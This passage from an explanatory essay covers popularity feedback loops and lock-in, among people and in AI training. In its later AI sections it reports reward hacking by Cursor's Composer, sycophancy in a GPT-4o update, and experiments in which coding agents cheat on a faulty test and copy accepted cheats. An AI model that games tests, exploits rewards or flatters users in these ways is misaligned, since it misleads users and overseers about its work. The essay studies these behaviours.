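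| Netflix | Yes, by searching for it | Viewing data enters later training |
| Short-video feed | Rarely, because videos play one after another | Viewing data changes later feeds |
| Coding assistant | Yes, if they know that it exists | New code may enter a later model's training data |
| Assistant that cites from memory | Yes, if they search for papers themselves | New papers may enter a later model's training data |

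A short-video feed breaks the condition most clearly. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, a typical user gets about 400 videos a day from a pool of billions. A video outside the feed has little chance of becoming popular, so without some exploration such a feed is more prone to lock-in than a music chart. Netflix is an intermediate case. According to Aridor and colleagues, its recommendations account for about 80% of viewing, so viewers can still find a neglected title in other ways.

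Assistants leave every option available in principle, but they can turn a small lead into near-unanimous advice. When Twist and colleagues asked eight models for the initial code of a database project, every model used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of its answers. SQLAlchemy may well have been the best choice, but models could favor a worse library just as consistently.

Suppose 40% of programmers would choose library A on their own and 60% would choose B. An assistant always picks whichever library is commoner in its training data, developers regularly retrain it on new code, and a proportion *a* of that code follows its choice. If A is ahead, its share of new code is

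*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*)

This is more than half whenever *a* exceeds one sixth, in which case A keeps its majority even though most programmers would prefer B. The proportion is likely to be higher when an AI agent writes the whole program, because the user may never learn that B exists.

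## When users adopt a model's views and then train its successor

The programmers in that example kept their own tastes, and 60% would still have preferred library B. A loop could also change the tastes themselves. Users pick up a view from a model, developers train the next model on what those users write and approve of, and the next model's answers express the view more confidently. Quality then becomes hard to measure by asking people who can't see what others chose, because the model may already have influenced them.

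### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such a loop can leave a whole population certain of something false. They call it "lock-in" when ideas reach "a dominant and persistent position", whether or not a more appealing alternative exists.

In the model, one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity, such as the temperature of a lake. Everyone takes a new measurement in each round. The measurements contain random errors that cancel out over time, so anyone who kept measuring alone would eventually find the right answer. But people also combine the AI's estimate with their own measurements, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. The AI does the same with the people's estimates.

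Each side wrongly treats the other's estimate as independent evidence. Suppose Ana measures 14 degrees and tells the AI, which moves its estimate towards 14. Ana sees the new estimate, takes it as confirmation and reports 14 with more confidence. She has counted one measurement twice, and the AI will count it a third time when it updates on her new report.

Two numbers describe trust. A person accepts a fraction λ₂ of the AI's stated confidence, and the AI accepts a fraction λ₁ of each person's. One unit of confidence in the AI therefore adds λ₂ to each of *N* − 1 people, and the AI takes back λ₁ of each addition. After a round trip, the unit has become (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The threshold is

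(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

At or below this threshold, the group settles on the truth. Above it, each pass through the model amplifies the group's existing views, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has zero probability of settling on the truth.

With *N* = 101, there are 100 people, and the threshold is 100λ₁λ₂ = 1. The loop reaches it when each side accepts a tenth of the other's confidence. If each accepts a fifth, the product is 4, so confidence quadruples every two rounds. After 20 rounds, the loop has multiplied the earliest confidence by about a million, while each person has only 20 measurements of their own, so new measurements have almost no effect.

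A belief is "false" in this theorem if it isn't exactly right. In the example with a product of 4, the earliest measurements dominate, but they come from 100 people whose errors largely cancel. By the model's equations, the group's estimate would typically be off by less than a tenth as much as a single measurement. The group is therefore nearly right but far too confident. This overconfidence would do the most damage if the lake later warmed, because people would ignore their thermometers.

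### What the threshold assumes

The result depends heavily on trust staying the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may give less weight to each member of a larger group. If the AI averaged the people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/100 in a group of 100 people. The product would then equal λ₂, which stays below 1 as long as people trust the AI less than themselves. A reward model works more like an average, since its estimate of how strongly people prefer one answer to another does not rise just because more people take part.

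People might also notice the double counting, and everyone might subtract their own past statements from what the AI tells them. This would hardly help, because Ana's measurement also returns to her through the other 99 people, whom the AI has influenced. The product would fall only from 100λ₁λ₂ to 99λ₁λ₂. People could reduce the echo more by leaving out what they had learned from the AI when they reported their beliefs. With a product of 4, they would have to leave out more than three quarters of that information for the echo to die away.

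Evidence from outside the group is a third possible safeguard. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI capabilities that don't come from people, but leave open how these interact with the loop. In their equations, a steady supply of extra measurements would not be enough above the threshold, because the evidence grows at a constant rate while confidence grows exponentially. Outside evidence works if it also makes the AI rely less on users. For example, a model trained on arithmetic with an automatic check can learn sums without relying on users' opinions, so λ₁ is close to zero.

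In a second model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people do average beliefs. Each person gets one piece of evidence at the start and none afterwards. People then repeatedly average their neighbours' beliefs with the output of an AI that trains on everyone's beliefs. The group always reaches a consensus, which is better the closer it is to the average of the original evidence. If the AI updates too quickly, practically no way of weighting its training data improves the consensus across a broad range of social networks. If it updates slowly enough, some weightings do. A fast-updating AI may still help in a particular network, but its designers can't count on that without knowing the network well.

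Giving each user a personal model would make the loops smaller. With one person and one AI, the threshold is λ₁λ₂ = 1, so at least one side would have to trust the other more than itself. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates authors and a model that adapt to one another's language. Diversity among authors fell from about 0.175 to 0.057 when the model learned from all of them together, but ended at 0.171 when the feedback stayed specific to each author.

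### A simulated crowd

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, to run 100 agents that held opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model read all the opinions and summarized them. The agents, which had been told that this copy was an expert, consulted it and then revised their opinions.

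On all four topics, opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple averaging would have brought a divided group together in the middle, so something else must have pushed the agents towards an extreme. It could have been chance early in the run, or a leaning that all copies of GPT-4.1-nano share. Checking whether a topic ends at the same extreme in every run would help to tell which.

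The agents also had no way to learn anything new about the topics. The simulation therefore shows that a group can reach agreement through discussion alone, but not whether new evidence would have broken that agreement.

### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from people in WildChat, a public record of 837,989 conversations in which 167,062 people used OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Their main measure of diversity ranges from 0, if the concepts are identical, to 1, if they are all unrelated. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

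If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. For these value-laden concepts, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, it fell among users of both models.

The second test checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to a newer version of a model. The main measure turned downwards at all three switches with enough data. But at the most recent GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six measures showed a significant drop, and one pointed upwards.

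The third test followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for the person, date, language and other factors. All six estimates of the effect of version switches were negative, but only two were significant, and the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07). The six measures also overlap a good deal, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

Even a clear drop at a switch would not show that the loop caused it. A new version differs from the old one in its abilities, style, refusals and training cutoff, any of which could change what people ask about or which people keep coming back. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that something else happening at about the same time could also have caused the drop. The measure also tracks only the topics people type about, which may change while their beliefs stay the same.

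A better test would randomly assign people to one of two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included recent user messages. Only a company with its own chatbot could easily do this.

### How far people follow a biased AI

The loop can only work if people absorb a model's views. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether they do, in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first experiment, 50 people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and said whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

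A neural network trained on these answers said "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants then judged other groups of faces. After each judgement, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. The share of their initial judgements that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before they had seen any of the network's answers to 61.4% in the last block of trials. A third group of people saw other people's answers instead of the network's, and their initial judgements did not shift significantly.

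The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When a picture barely helps predict which label people will choose, always guessing the more common label is the most accurate strategy. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. With accurate labels and the same slight bias, it reproduced the bias without exaggerating it. As with coffee and tea under a small β, a slight majority became a near-certainty without any early luck.

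People's respect for AI also contributed. In the last block, participants reached only 55.3% when the experimenters presented the network's answers as another person's, and 54.6% when they presented human answers as an AI's.

In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised participants' average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less. This matters for the double-counting model because people can hardly discount an influence they underestimate.

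These experiments cover one turn of the loop, because nobody trained a second network on the people the first had influenced. They also concern split-second judgements on which people have no settled opinion. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) studied 266 people and 50 controversial topics. Some participants debated a chatbot, while others read a fixed statement. People's opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's position shifted considerably towards theirs, and more so when it had personal information about them. On such topics, a successor trained on the conversations might mostly learn what users already believed.

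### Training on users' reactions

Some companies now train models on how users respond, so users' tastes shape the next model more directly. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

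The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in small-scale tests had responded well. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

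The episode is weak evidence of a popularity loop. People sometimes prefer to be agreed with, and a reward that reflects this preference should make a model more agreeable each time the training is rerun, even without a loop. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. There would be a loop if flattery led users to reward flattery more the next time. This is plausible, since *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which sycophantic answers increased people's trust in a model, preference for it and dependence on it. But OpenAI withdrew the update too soon to show whether users' ratings would have changed.

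Meta measured the effect of such a reward more directly. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on an answer, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it, with different weights, to rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned real users to the resulting models.

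| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had received hearts about twice as often as the average message. Training therefore favoured farewells, and in some conversations the most heavily trained model said goodbye in every answer, even though the user was still typing. Like the goblins, this habit had a systematic cause in the feedback. A second round of training on the new conversations could have strengthened it, or users tired of being dismissed could have stopped leaving hearts, but Han and colleagues report only one round.

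The code editor Cursor repeats the cycle many times a day. Its Tab feature suggests the next change to a program, and the user accepts or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, or *p* − 0.25, so the model should make one only when *p* is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

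This reward has the same weakness as a ranking that hides songs, because users can't accept a suggestion that the model has stopped offering. Random variation in the model's behaviour during training offers some protection, as long as the suggestion still appears occasionally.

Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, can receive an update every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies and kept 2.3% more of the model's edits. But the model learned to exploit the reward. The developers had discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer issued invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty for failing. It also began asking needless questions instead of making risky edits. The developers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

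None of these projects tested whether users' tastes had changed. A company could find out by giving some people a new style of answer and others the old style for several months, then asking both groups to rate the same unlabelled answers. If the first group had come to prefer the new style, its ratings would no longer be an independent check on the model.

### Copying between agents without retraining

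AI agents can also influence one another while they work, without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. Vaid forbade any trick to pass the test and told the agents to report the fault. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the models' parameters stayed fixed throughout.

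When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The first accepted cheat had the largest effect, much as the first donation did on Kickstarter. With GPT-4.1, cheating rose from 9% to 86% after one accepted cheat and to 94% after three.

Agents may have taken the accepted cheat as permission or simply learned a trick that worked, and the experiments support both explanations. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered. But 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Copying a working solution also differs from following a crowd, because the cheat passed a test that honest work could not.

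Chance matters most when few agents cheat at first. In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work, when their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, about 6% did. If agents cheat independently, a team of 16 would almost always include a cheater from the start at the higher rate. At the lower rate, a team of four would start with one about a fifth of the time, so chance would decide which teams ended up cheating.

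Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task. It also depended on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

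Without retraining, the effect mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of the time for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats that enter a training set would have a lasting effect. Developers who choose examples by whether the code passed its tests could easily include these cheats, and the next model might then cheat without having seen a teammate do it.

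## What reduces runaway popularity among people

The obvious way to weaken a popularity loop is to hide what others chose, because people can't copy choices they can't see. Vaid's agents, similarly, seldom cheated until they saw a cheat that had been accepted. The drawback is that other people's choices also help us find good options.

A remedy may reduce only inequality or only unpredictability, so the table lists the two effects separately. It also shows how much of the evidence comes from tests.

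| Remedy | Inequality | Unpredictability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the counts | Lower | Lower in Music Lab, no clear change in a later test | Experiments |
| Randomise the order | Lower | Lower than when popular items come first | Experiments |
| Rank by estimated quality | Lower in an experiment, higher in a simulation | Lower | Experiment and simulation |
| Collect independent answers first | Not measured | Fewer accidental majorities | Experiments, with exceptions |
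| Spread early support widely | Probably lower | Probably lower | Inference from an experiment |
| Label only clear leaders | Probably lower | Probably lower | Inference from theory |
| Hide past awards from reviewers | Probably lower | Probably lower | Inference from grant records |
| Draw lots among similar applicants | Unclear | Unclear | Inference from grant records |

### Hiding the counts and changing the order

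Music Lab's ranked list put the songs with the highest counts in the best positions, so it didn't show whether a website should change the counts or the positions. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, partly separated the two. They recruited 1,621 people through Google advertisements and showed each person a column of ten science stories, taken from press releases about recent breakthroughs. Each participant opened one story, read it and chose whether to recommend it.

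The experiment compared four ways of presenting the stories, each in four parallel worlds of about 100 people. In half the worlds, a bar beside each story showed how many recommendations it had received relative to the most recommended story. Some worlds ranked stories by estimated quality, defined as the proportion of a story's readers who recommended it.

| Order of stories | Popularity bars | Top story's average share | Gini coefficient |
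|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommended first | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Highest estimated quality first | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Highest estimated quality first | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random for each visitor | No | 19% | 0.35 |

The two middle rows differ only in the bars, so hiding them reduced the top story's share from 35% to 27%. Shuffling the order as well brought it down to 19%. Equal shares among ten stories would be 10%, but each world produced only about 40 recommendations, so some story would get ahead by luck.

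In this experiment, hiding the popularity bars made success more equal, but it had no clear effect on how unpredictable success was when the stories were in order of quality. Abeliuk and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 50 worlds in each of the two conditions to detect a difference as small as the one they saw.

No world hid the bars while keeping the most recommended stories at the top, as a website would if it removed its download counts but kept its chart. This would probably reduce runaway popularity less than changing the order would. Even in the random order without bars, the top place attracted about 30% of clicks. Abeliuk and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg, in which social influence affected popularity about half as much as position and content did.

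Lerman and Hogg also tried the milder change of putting the most recently recommended item first. This reduced inequality and made the results more predictable. An item stays at the top only until someone recommends a different one, so an early lead can't keep it there for long.

### Ranking by estimated quality

A random order gives weak stories the top place as often as good ones. Ranking by quality is meant to give the top places to better stories. Suppose 40 people open one story and 16 recommend it, while 10 people open another and 5 recommend it. A popularity ranking puts the first story on top because it has more recommendations. A quality ranking puts the second on top because 50% of its readers recommended it, compared with 40% for the first.

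This works only if a story's position affects how many people open it but not the share of those readers who like it. Abeliuk and colleagues found no detectable effect of position or of the presentation on the proportion of readers who recommended a story, which agrees with Krumme and colleagues' reanalysis of Music Lab. But Abeliuk and colleagues' test used ten stories in ten positions, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

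With bars visible in both cases, outcomes were significantly more predictable under the quality ranking than under the popularity ranking. The popularity ranking produced a different winner in each of its four worlds, and two of the winners were among the weaker stories. Under the quality ranking, two stories of similar quality won two worlds each. The random order also seems to have produced four different leaders, but with much smaller leads. It kept any one story from dominating but did little to identify the best one.

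These results warrant caution for three reasons. First, Abeliuk and colleagues estimated quality from the readers of all sixteen worlds combined, so at any moment every quality-ranked world listed the stories in the same order. An early error in the estimates would have pushed all of these worlds in the same direction, which makes them look more predictable than separate markets would be. A real website can learn only from its own history. Second, the statistical test treated the six pairs of worlds in each condition as independent, though they came from only four worlds. Third, the stories were close in quality, with roughly 35% to 50% of readers recommending each, so even a weak winner was not much worse than the best story.

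Quality ranking can also fail when a good item looks dull. In their earlier simulation of Music Lab, Abeliuk and colleagues scored a song by multiplying the visibility of its place, the appeal of its title and the chance that someone who plays it will download it. Suppose listeners download one song 60% of the times they play it and another 40%, but the weaker song's title is four times as appealing. If the top place doubles a song's visibility, the better song scores 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2 there, and the weaker one scores 1 × 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 in the lower place. The weaker song will dominate even though the site ranks it lower.

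They tested a market of this kind in which the best songs had the least appealing titles. Their ranking no longer settled on the same song every time, but it did settle on one of the four best. Ranking by downloads gave much worse songs a chance of winning. Luck still decided the winner under their ranking, but it did little harm because it only decided among songs that were nearly as good as each other.

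### What hiding popularity costs

Hiding the counts can reduce downloads. The same paper proves that if the site knows each song's quality and chooses the best order for every new visitor, showing the counts produces at least as many downloads on average as any ranking that hides them. In the paper's model, the chance that a visitor plays a song rises with the song's download count. The expected number of downloads per visitor never falls as the counts build up, whereas without counts it stays where it started.

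For example, suppose two songs are equally visible and have equally appealing titles, but listeners who play them download one 60% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If nobody sees download counts, visitors try each song equally often, and 40% of visits end in a download. Now suppose visitors see that the songs have 6 and 2 downloads, the expected ratio, and each title's appeal counts as much as one download. The next visitor plays the better song with probability 7/10, which raises the chance of a download to 48%.

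If early luck had reversed the counts, the chance would be only 32%. The proof is about averages, and it assumes that the site's operators already know which songs are good. It doesn't justify showing the counts on a site where the operators rank songs by popularity and can't tell a lucky song from a good one.

Still, popularity counts are useful enough that a site should hesitate before hiding them all. In Music Lab, the counts seem to have misled the first listeners and then helped later ones find good songs. Without popularity information, people must also spend more time searching or settle for whatever they happen to try.

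*A normative theory of luck* argues that popular choices are informative when people judge independently, but that the more popular option can be the worse one when social influence is strong. A popularity count is therefore most useful to later visitors if the people who produced it could not see it. As a compromise, a site could hide the totals at first and show them later.

### Collecting answers before showing the totals

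Suppose 60% of people prefer the better of two options. A majority of the first five independent choices will favour the worse one 32% of the time, but a majority of 101 will do so only about 2% of the time. If 51% prefer the better option, a majority of 101 is still wrong about 42% of the time, but the mistake matters much less.

The quiz that supplied some of the evidence on lock-in was designed to test what happens without this precaution. Frey and van de Rijt, in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (2021), had people choose between two answers one after another. In the laboratory version, groups of about twelve people answered 30 questions. On 25 of these, most people who answered alone were right. Across eight sessions, that gave 200 majorities for each condition:

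| What participants saw | Correct majorities |
|---|---|
| No earlier answers | 179 of 200 |
| Running totals of earlier answers | 160 of 200 |

The groups that did not see the totals did better in seven of the eight sessions and tied in the other. But Frey and van de Rijt also found that seeing the totals made individual answers more accurate.

Yang and Grenier use three groups of three people to explain how seeing earlier answers can make individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. When everyone answers alone, two people in each group are right, so six of the nine individuals and all three majorities are correct. When people can see earlier answers, the person who was wrong in two of the groups joins the correct majority. In the third group, the person who is wrong happens to answer first, and one of the others follows. Now seven of the nine individuals are right, but only two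 of the three majorities are, because the additional correct answers came in groups that already had a correct majority.

In larger online groups, people corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities on difficult questions showed no sign of shrinking. The second fifty people in a group also followed the totals more strongly than the first fifty, so a mistaken majority could gain influence over time.

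Independent answers are a poor remedy when most people share the same mistake. If 60% of people are wrong on their own, a group of 100 independent people has less than a 2% chance of a correct majority. Running totals make the result less predictable, which can help when the predictable result is wrong, because a few early correct answers have a chance to spread. On questions that most people got wrong alone, the proportion of 100-person groups with a correct majority rose from 9% without totals to 30% with them. The laboratory groups showed a similar but less certain improvement, and online groups of 15 showed none.

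Evidence from juries also counts against the remedy. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that experimental juries reached correct verdicts more often when members voted in turn than when they voted at the same time, which led to too many wrongful acquittals. Wrongful convictions were extremely rare but occurred only when members voted in turn, so someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is far worse than a wrongful acquittal might still prefer simultaneous voting.

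Group members could also answer independently, see everyone's answers and then revise their own. Yang and Grenier's model predicts that with moderate social influence this improves the majority's answer on easy questions, whereas answering in turn makes it worse. They recommend online polls that reveal all votes at once, or the Delphi method, in which experts write their judgements privately before seeing each other's. But *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of the Delphi method and found that groups still easily went wrong on questions with one compelling wrong answer.

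### How many revisions to allow

An experiment on numerical estimates suggests that groups should keep their first answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in groups of twelve, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

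When students could see others' estimates, their own estimates moved closer together. The group's combined estimate became only slightly more accurate, most clearly when students saw the average. They also grew more confident than students who saw none of the others' estimates.

An identity helps to explain what they lost:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

Error is the squared distance between an estimate and the true value, and diversity is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average. Suppose the true value is 10 and two people guess 6 and 12. Their average is 9, so its error is 1. The individual errors are 16 and 4, which average 10, and the diversity is 9. If the two people see each other's guesses and move to 8.5 and 9.5, the average and its error stay the same, but the average individual error falls to 1.25.

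Each person may have gained by seeing the others' guesses, but someone who consults the group is worse off. The range of the original guesses included the true answer, while the revised range of 8.5 to 9.5 excludes it. Lorenz and colleagues found the same tendency in their data, where the truth ended up closer to the edge of the group's range.

This also makes their result easier to reconcile with more favourable ones. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that sharing estimates improved accuracy about equally whether people saw all the estimates or only an average. Whether sharing helps may also depend on the group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that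 it depends on how the first estimates are distributed and how much a few people dominate the network.

How answers are combined can matter more than whether people saw one another's answers. The students' first estimates of the number of murders averaged 838 because a few guesses were enormous. The geometric mean, which gives much less weight to such guesses, was 174, far closer to the true number of 198.

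### Giving many candidates a small start

Early support seems to help most when a candidate has none. In the Kickstarter experiment that compared one planted donation with four, the first donation made far more difference than the next three. The experiment's percentages imply that if a sponsor gave one small donation to each of four projects, about three of them would attract another donor on average, compared with about 1.8 if the sponsor gave all four donations to one project.

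Giving every project a first donation should reduce inequality by removing the handicap of having no backers, and make success less dependent on who happens to receive the first donation. But nobody in that experiment gave a donation to every project on the site. If donors have a fixed amount to spend, some of the planted projects' gains may have come from projects that got nothing, and supporting all of them would then achieve less. A first donation may also be less persuasive once everyone knows that every project gets one.

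Another drawback of spreading support is that some projects need a minimum amount to work at all. An astronomer can do little with a quarter of the money for a telescope. The method suits petitions, reviews and small creative projects better, and a sponsor could exclude the plainly bad ones first.

### Labelling only clear leaders

A "most popular" label shows which option leads but not by how much. *The marginal majority effect* notes that this all-or-nothing information makes a majority harder to overturn, which suggests leaving the label off when the margin is thin.

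Suppose 45% of people choose option A when neither option has a label, and a label adds ten percentage points to an option's share. If the site always labels the leading option and A gets ahead by luck, A can stay ahead with 55%.

Now suppose the site labels an option only when its share exceeds 60%. At 51%, A has no label, gets 45% of new choices and falls behind. Even if luck raises A's share to 65%, the label brings it only 55% of new choices, so its share drifts below 60% and it loses the label. B could keep a label after earning one, because it would then get 65% of new choices. A stronger label that added 20 points could still lock A in, because A would also get 65% of new choices and stay above the threshold.

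The rule follows from the theory, but the experiments on marginal majorities did not test it. It might also have less effect than the example suggests. In two of those experiments, participants could work out the leader from the numbers, and they reacted to narrow majorities that the designers had not emphasised. To weaken this reaction, a site might have to round the numbers or hide them while the race was close, and visitors in a hurry would lose a convenient guide.

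### Grants and academic careers

An early success in science can be worth a lot of money. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. It ranks applicants by review scores and funds those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff had almost the same scores, so which of them got the money was close to chance.

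| Later outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, applicants who had narrowly won the first grant had received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who had narrowly missed it. Bol and colleagues found no corresponding difference in publications or citations, so better research doesn't seem to explain the gap.

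Funders could consider withholding information about past awards from reviewers. If reviewers treat an earlier grant as a sign of talent, hiding it would stop one lucky decision from influencing the next. But reviewers would also lose some information about ability, and winners would keep any advantage they get from having had the time and money to write a better proposal.

It also would not bring back the people who gave up. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 25% of the narrow losers and 44% of the narrow winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of all narrow losers would have won a grant instead of 10%. That would close almost a third of the gap between the two groups, provided the extra applicants were as strong as those who did apply. Bol and colleagues therefore suggest telling unsuccessful applicants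 how close they came, which costs almost nothing. They also raise the possibility of giving smaller grants to more people in fields where equipment is cheap.

Some reformers favour a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject weak proposals, fund any outstanding ones and draw lots among the rest. Near the Dutch cutoff, this would add little luck, since the scores there barely distinguished winners from losers, but it would make the luck visible. A later reviewer who knew that an applicant had won a draw would have less reason to take the grant as proof of talent, and an applicant who lost one would have less reason to give up.

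However, a lottery alone can't equalise what happens after the draw. The winner still has €250,000 and several years of research time that the loser doesn't, and may use them to achieve things that later reviewers can't and shouldn't ignore. A funder could limit this advantage by giving the losers of one draw better odds in the next, but might then sometimes pass over a stronger newcomer.

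## The same remedies in AI training and deployment

A grant lottery gives similar applicants an equal chance, and developers can try to do the same for a model's equally correct answers. Most other remedies for runaway popularity also have a rough counterpart in AI, though the evidence for them is uneven.

| Remedy among people | Closest counterpart in AI | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
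| Draw lots among similar applicants | Give rare correct answers more weight in training | Tests on three language models |
| Keep a group's first answers | Average an early and a late version of a model | Tests on small language models |
| Spread early support widely | Train on correct answers the model would rarely produce | Tests on small language models |
| Rank by estimated quality | Ask for ratings where the reward model is uncertain | One test with simulated raters |
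| Randomise the order | Reserve places for new items in recommendations | Experiments on large platforms |
| Hide past awards from reviewers | Check the feedback model against fresh results | One test, on research proposals |
| Collect independent answers first | Train several copies separately and compare them | Repeated runs, mostly for other purposes |
| Hide the counts | Keep AI agents from seeing what earlier agents chose | Two sets of experiments with agents |
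| Label only clear leaders | Treat very small differences in reward as ties | Inference |

Hiding the counts helps mainly in deployment, as with Vaid's and Chupilkin's agents, because training updates don't use a tally of past answers. Treating near-ties as ties would stop training from turning a 51 to 49 preference into a rule, but it would also discard small but real improvements.

### Giving rare correct answers more weight

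GRPO pushes every correct answer in a group equally, so the commoner solution gets the larger total push. Lochab and colleagues propose Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), which moves some of that push to rarer solutions. For each problem, the policy is to maximise

log *Z* − τ · KL(*u* ‖ *q*)

Here *Z* is the probability of giving any correct answer, *q* describes how the policy divides that probability among the correct answers, and *u* is an equal division. The number τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes an unequal division. Lochab and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective makes no errors and gives every correct answer the same probability.

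During training, the method can only reweight the correct answers in the current group. If there are *n* of them, answer *i* receives this share of their total push:

*w*ᵢ = (1 − τ)/*n* + τ · (1/*q*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/*q*ⱼ)

Suppose a group contains three copies of a solution that the policy produces with probability 0.30 and one copy of another that it produces with probability 0.10. GRPO gives 75% of the push to the first solution and 25% to the second. UCPO with τ at 1 would give each half. With τ at 0.2, a value Lochab and colleagues used in their experiments, the split is 70 to 30, so in a group like this UCPO weakens the loop but doesn't reverse it.

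The table shows the average share of problems solved on five sets of competition mathematics.

| Model | GRPO, one attempt | UCPO, one attempt | GRPO, 64 attempts | UCPO, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

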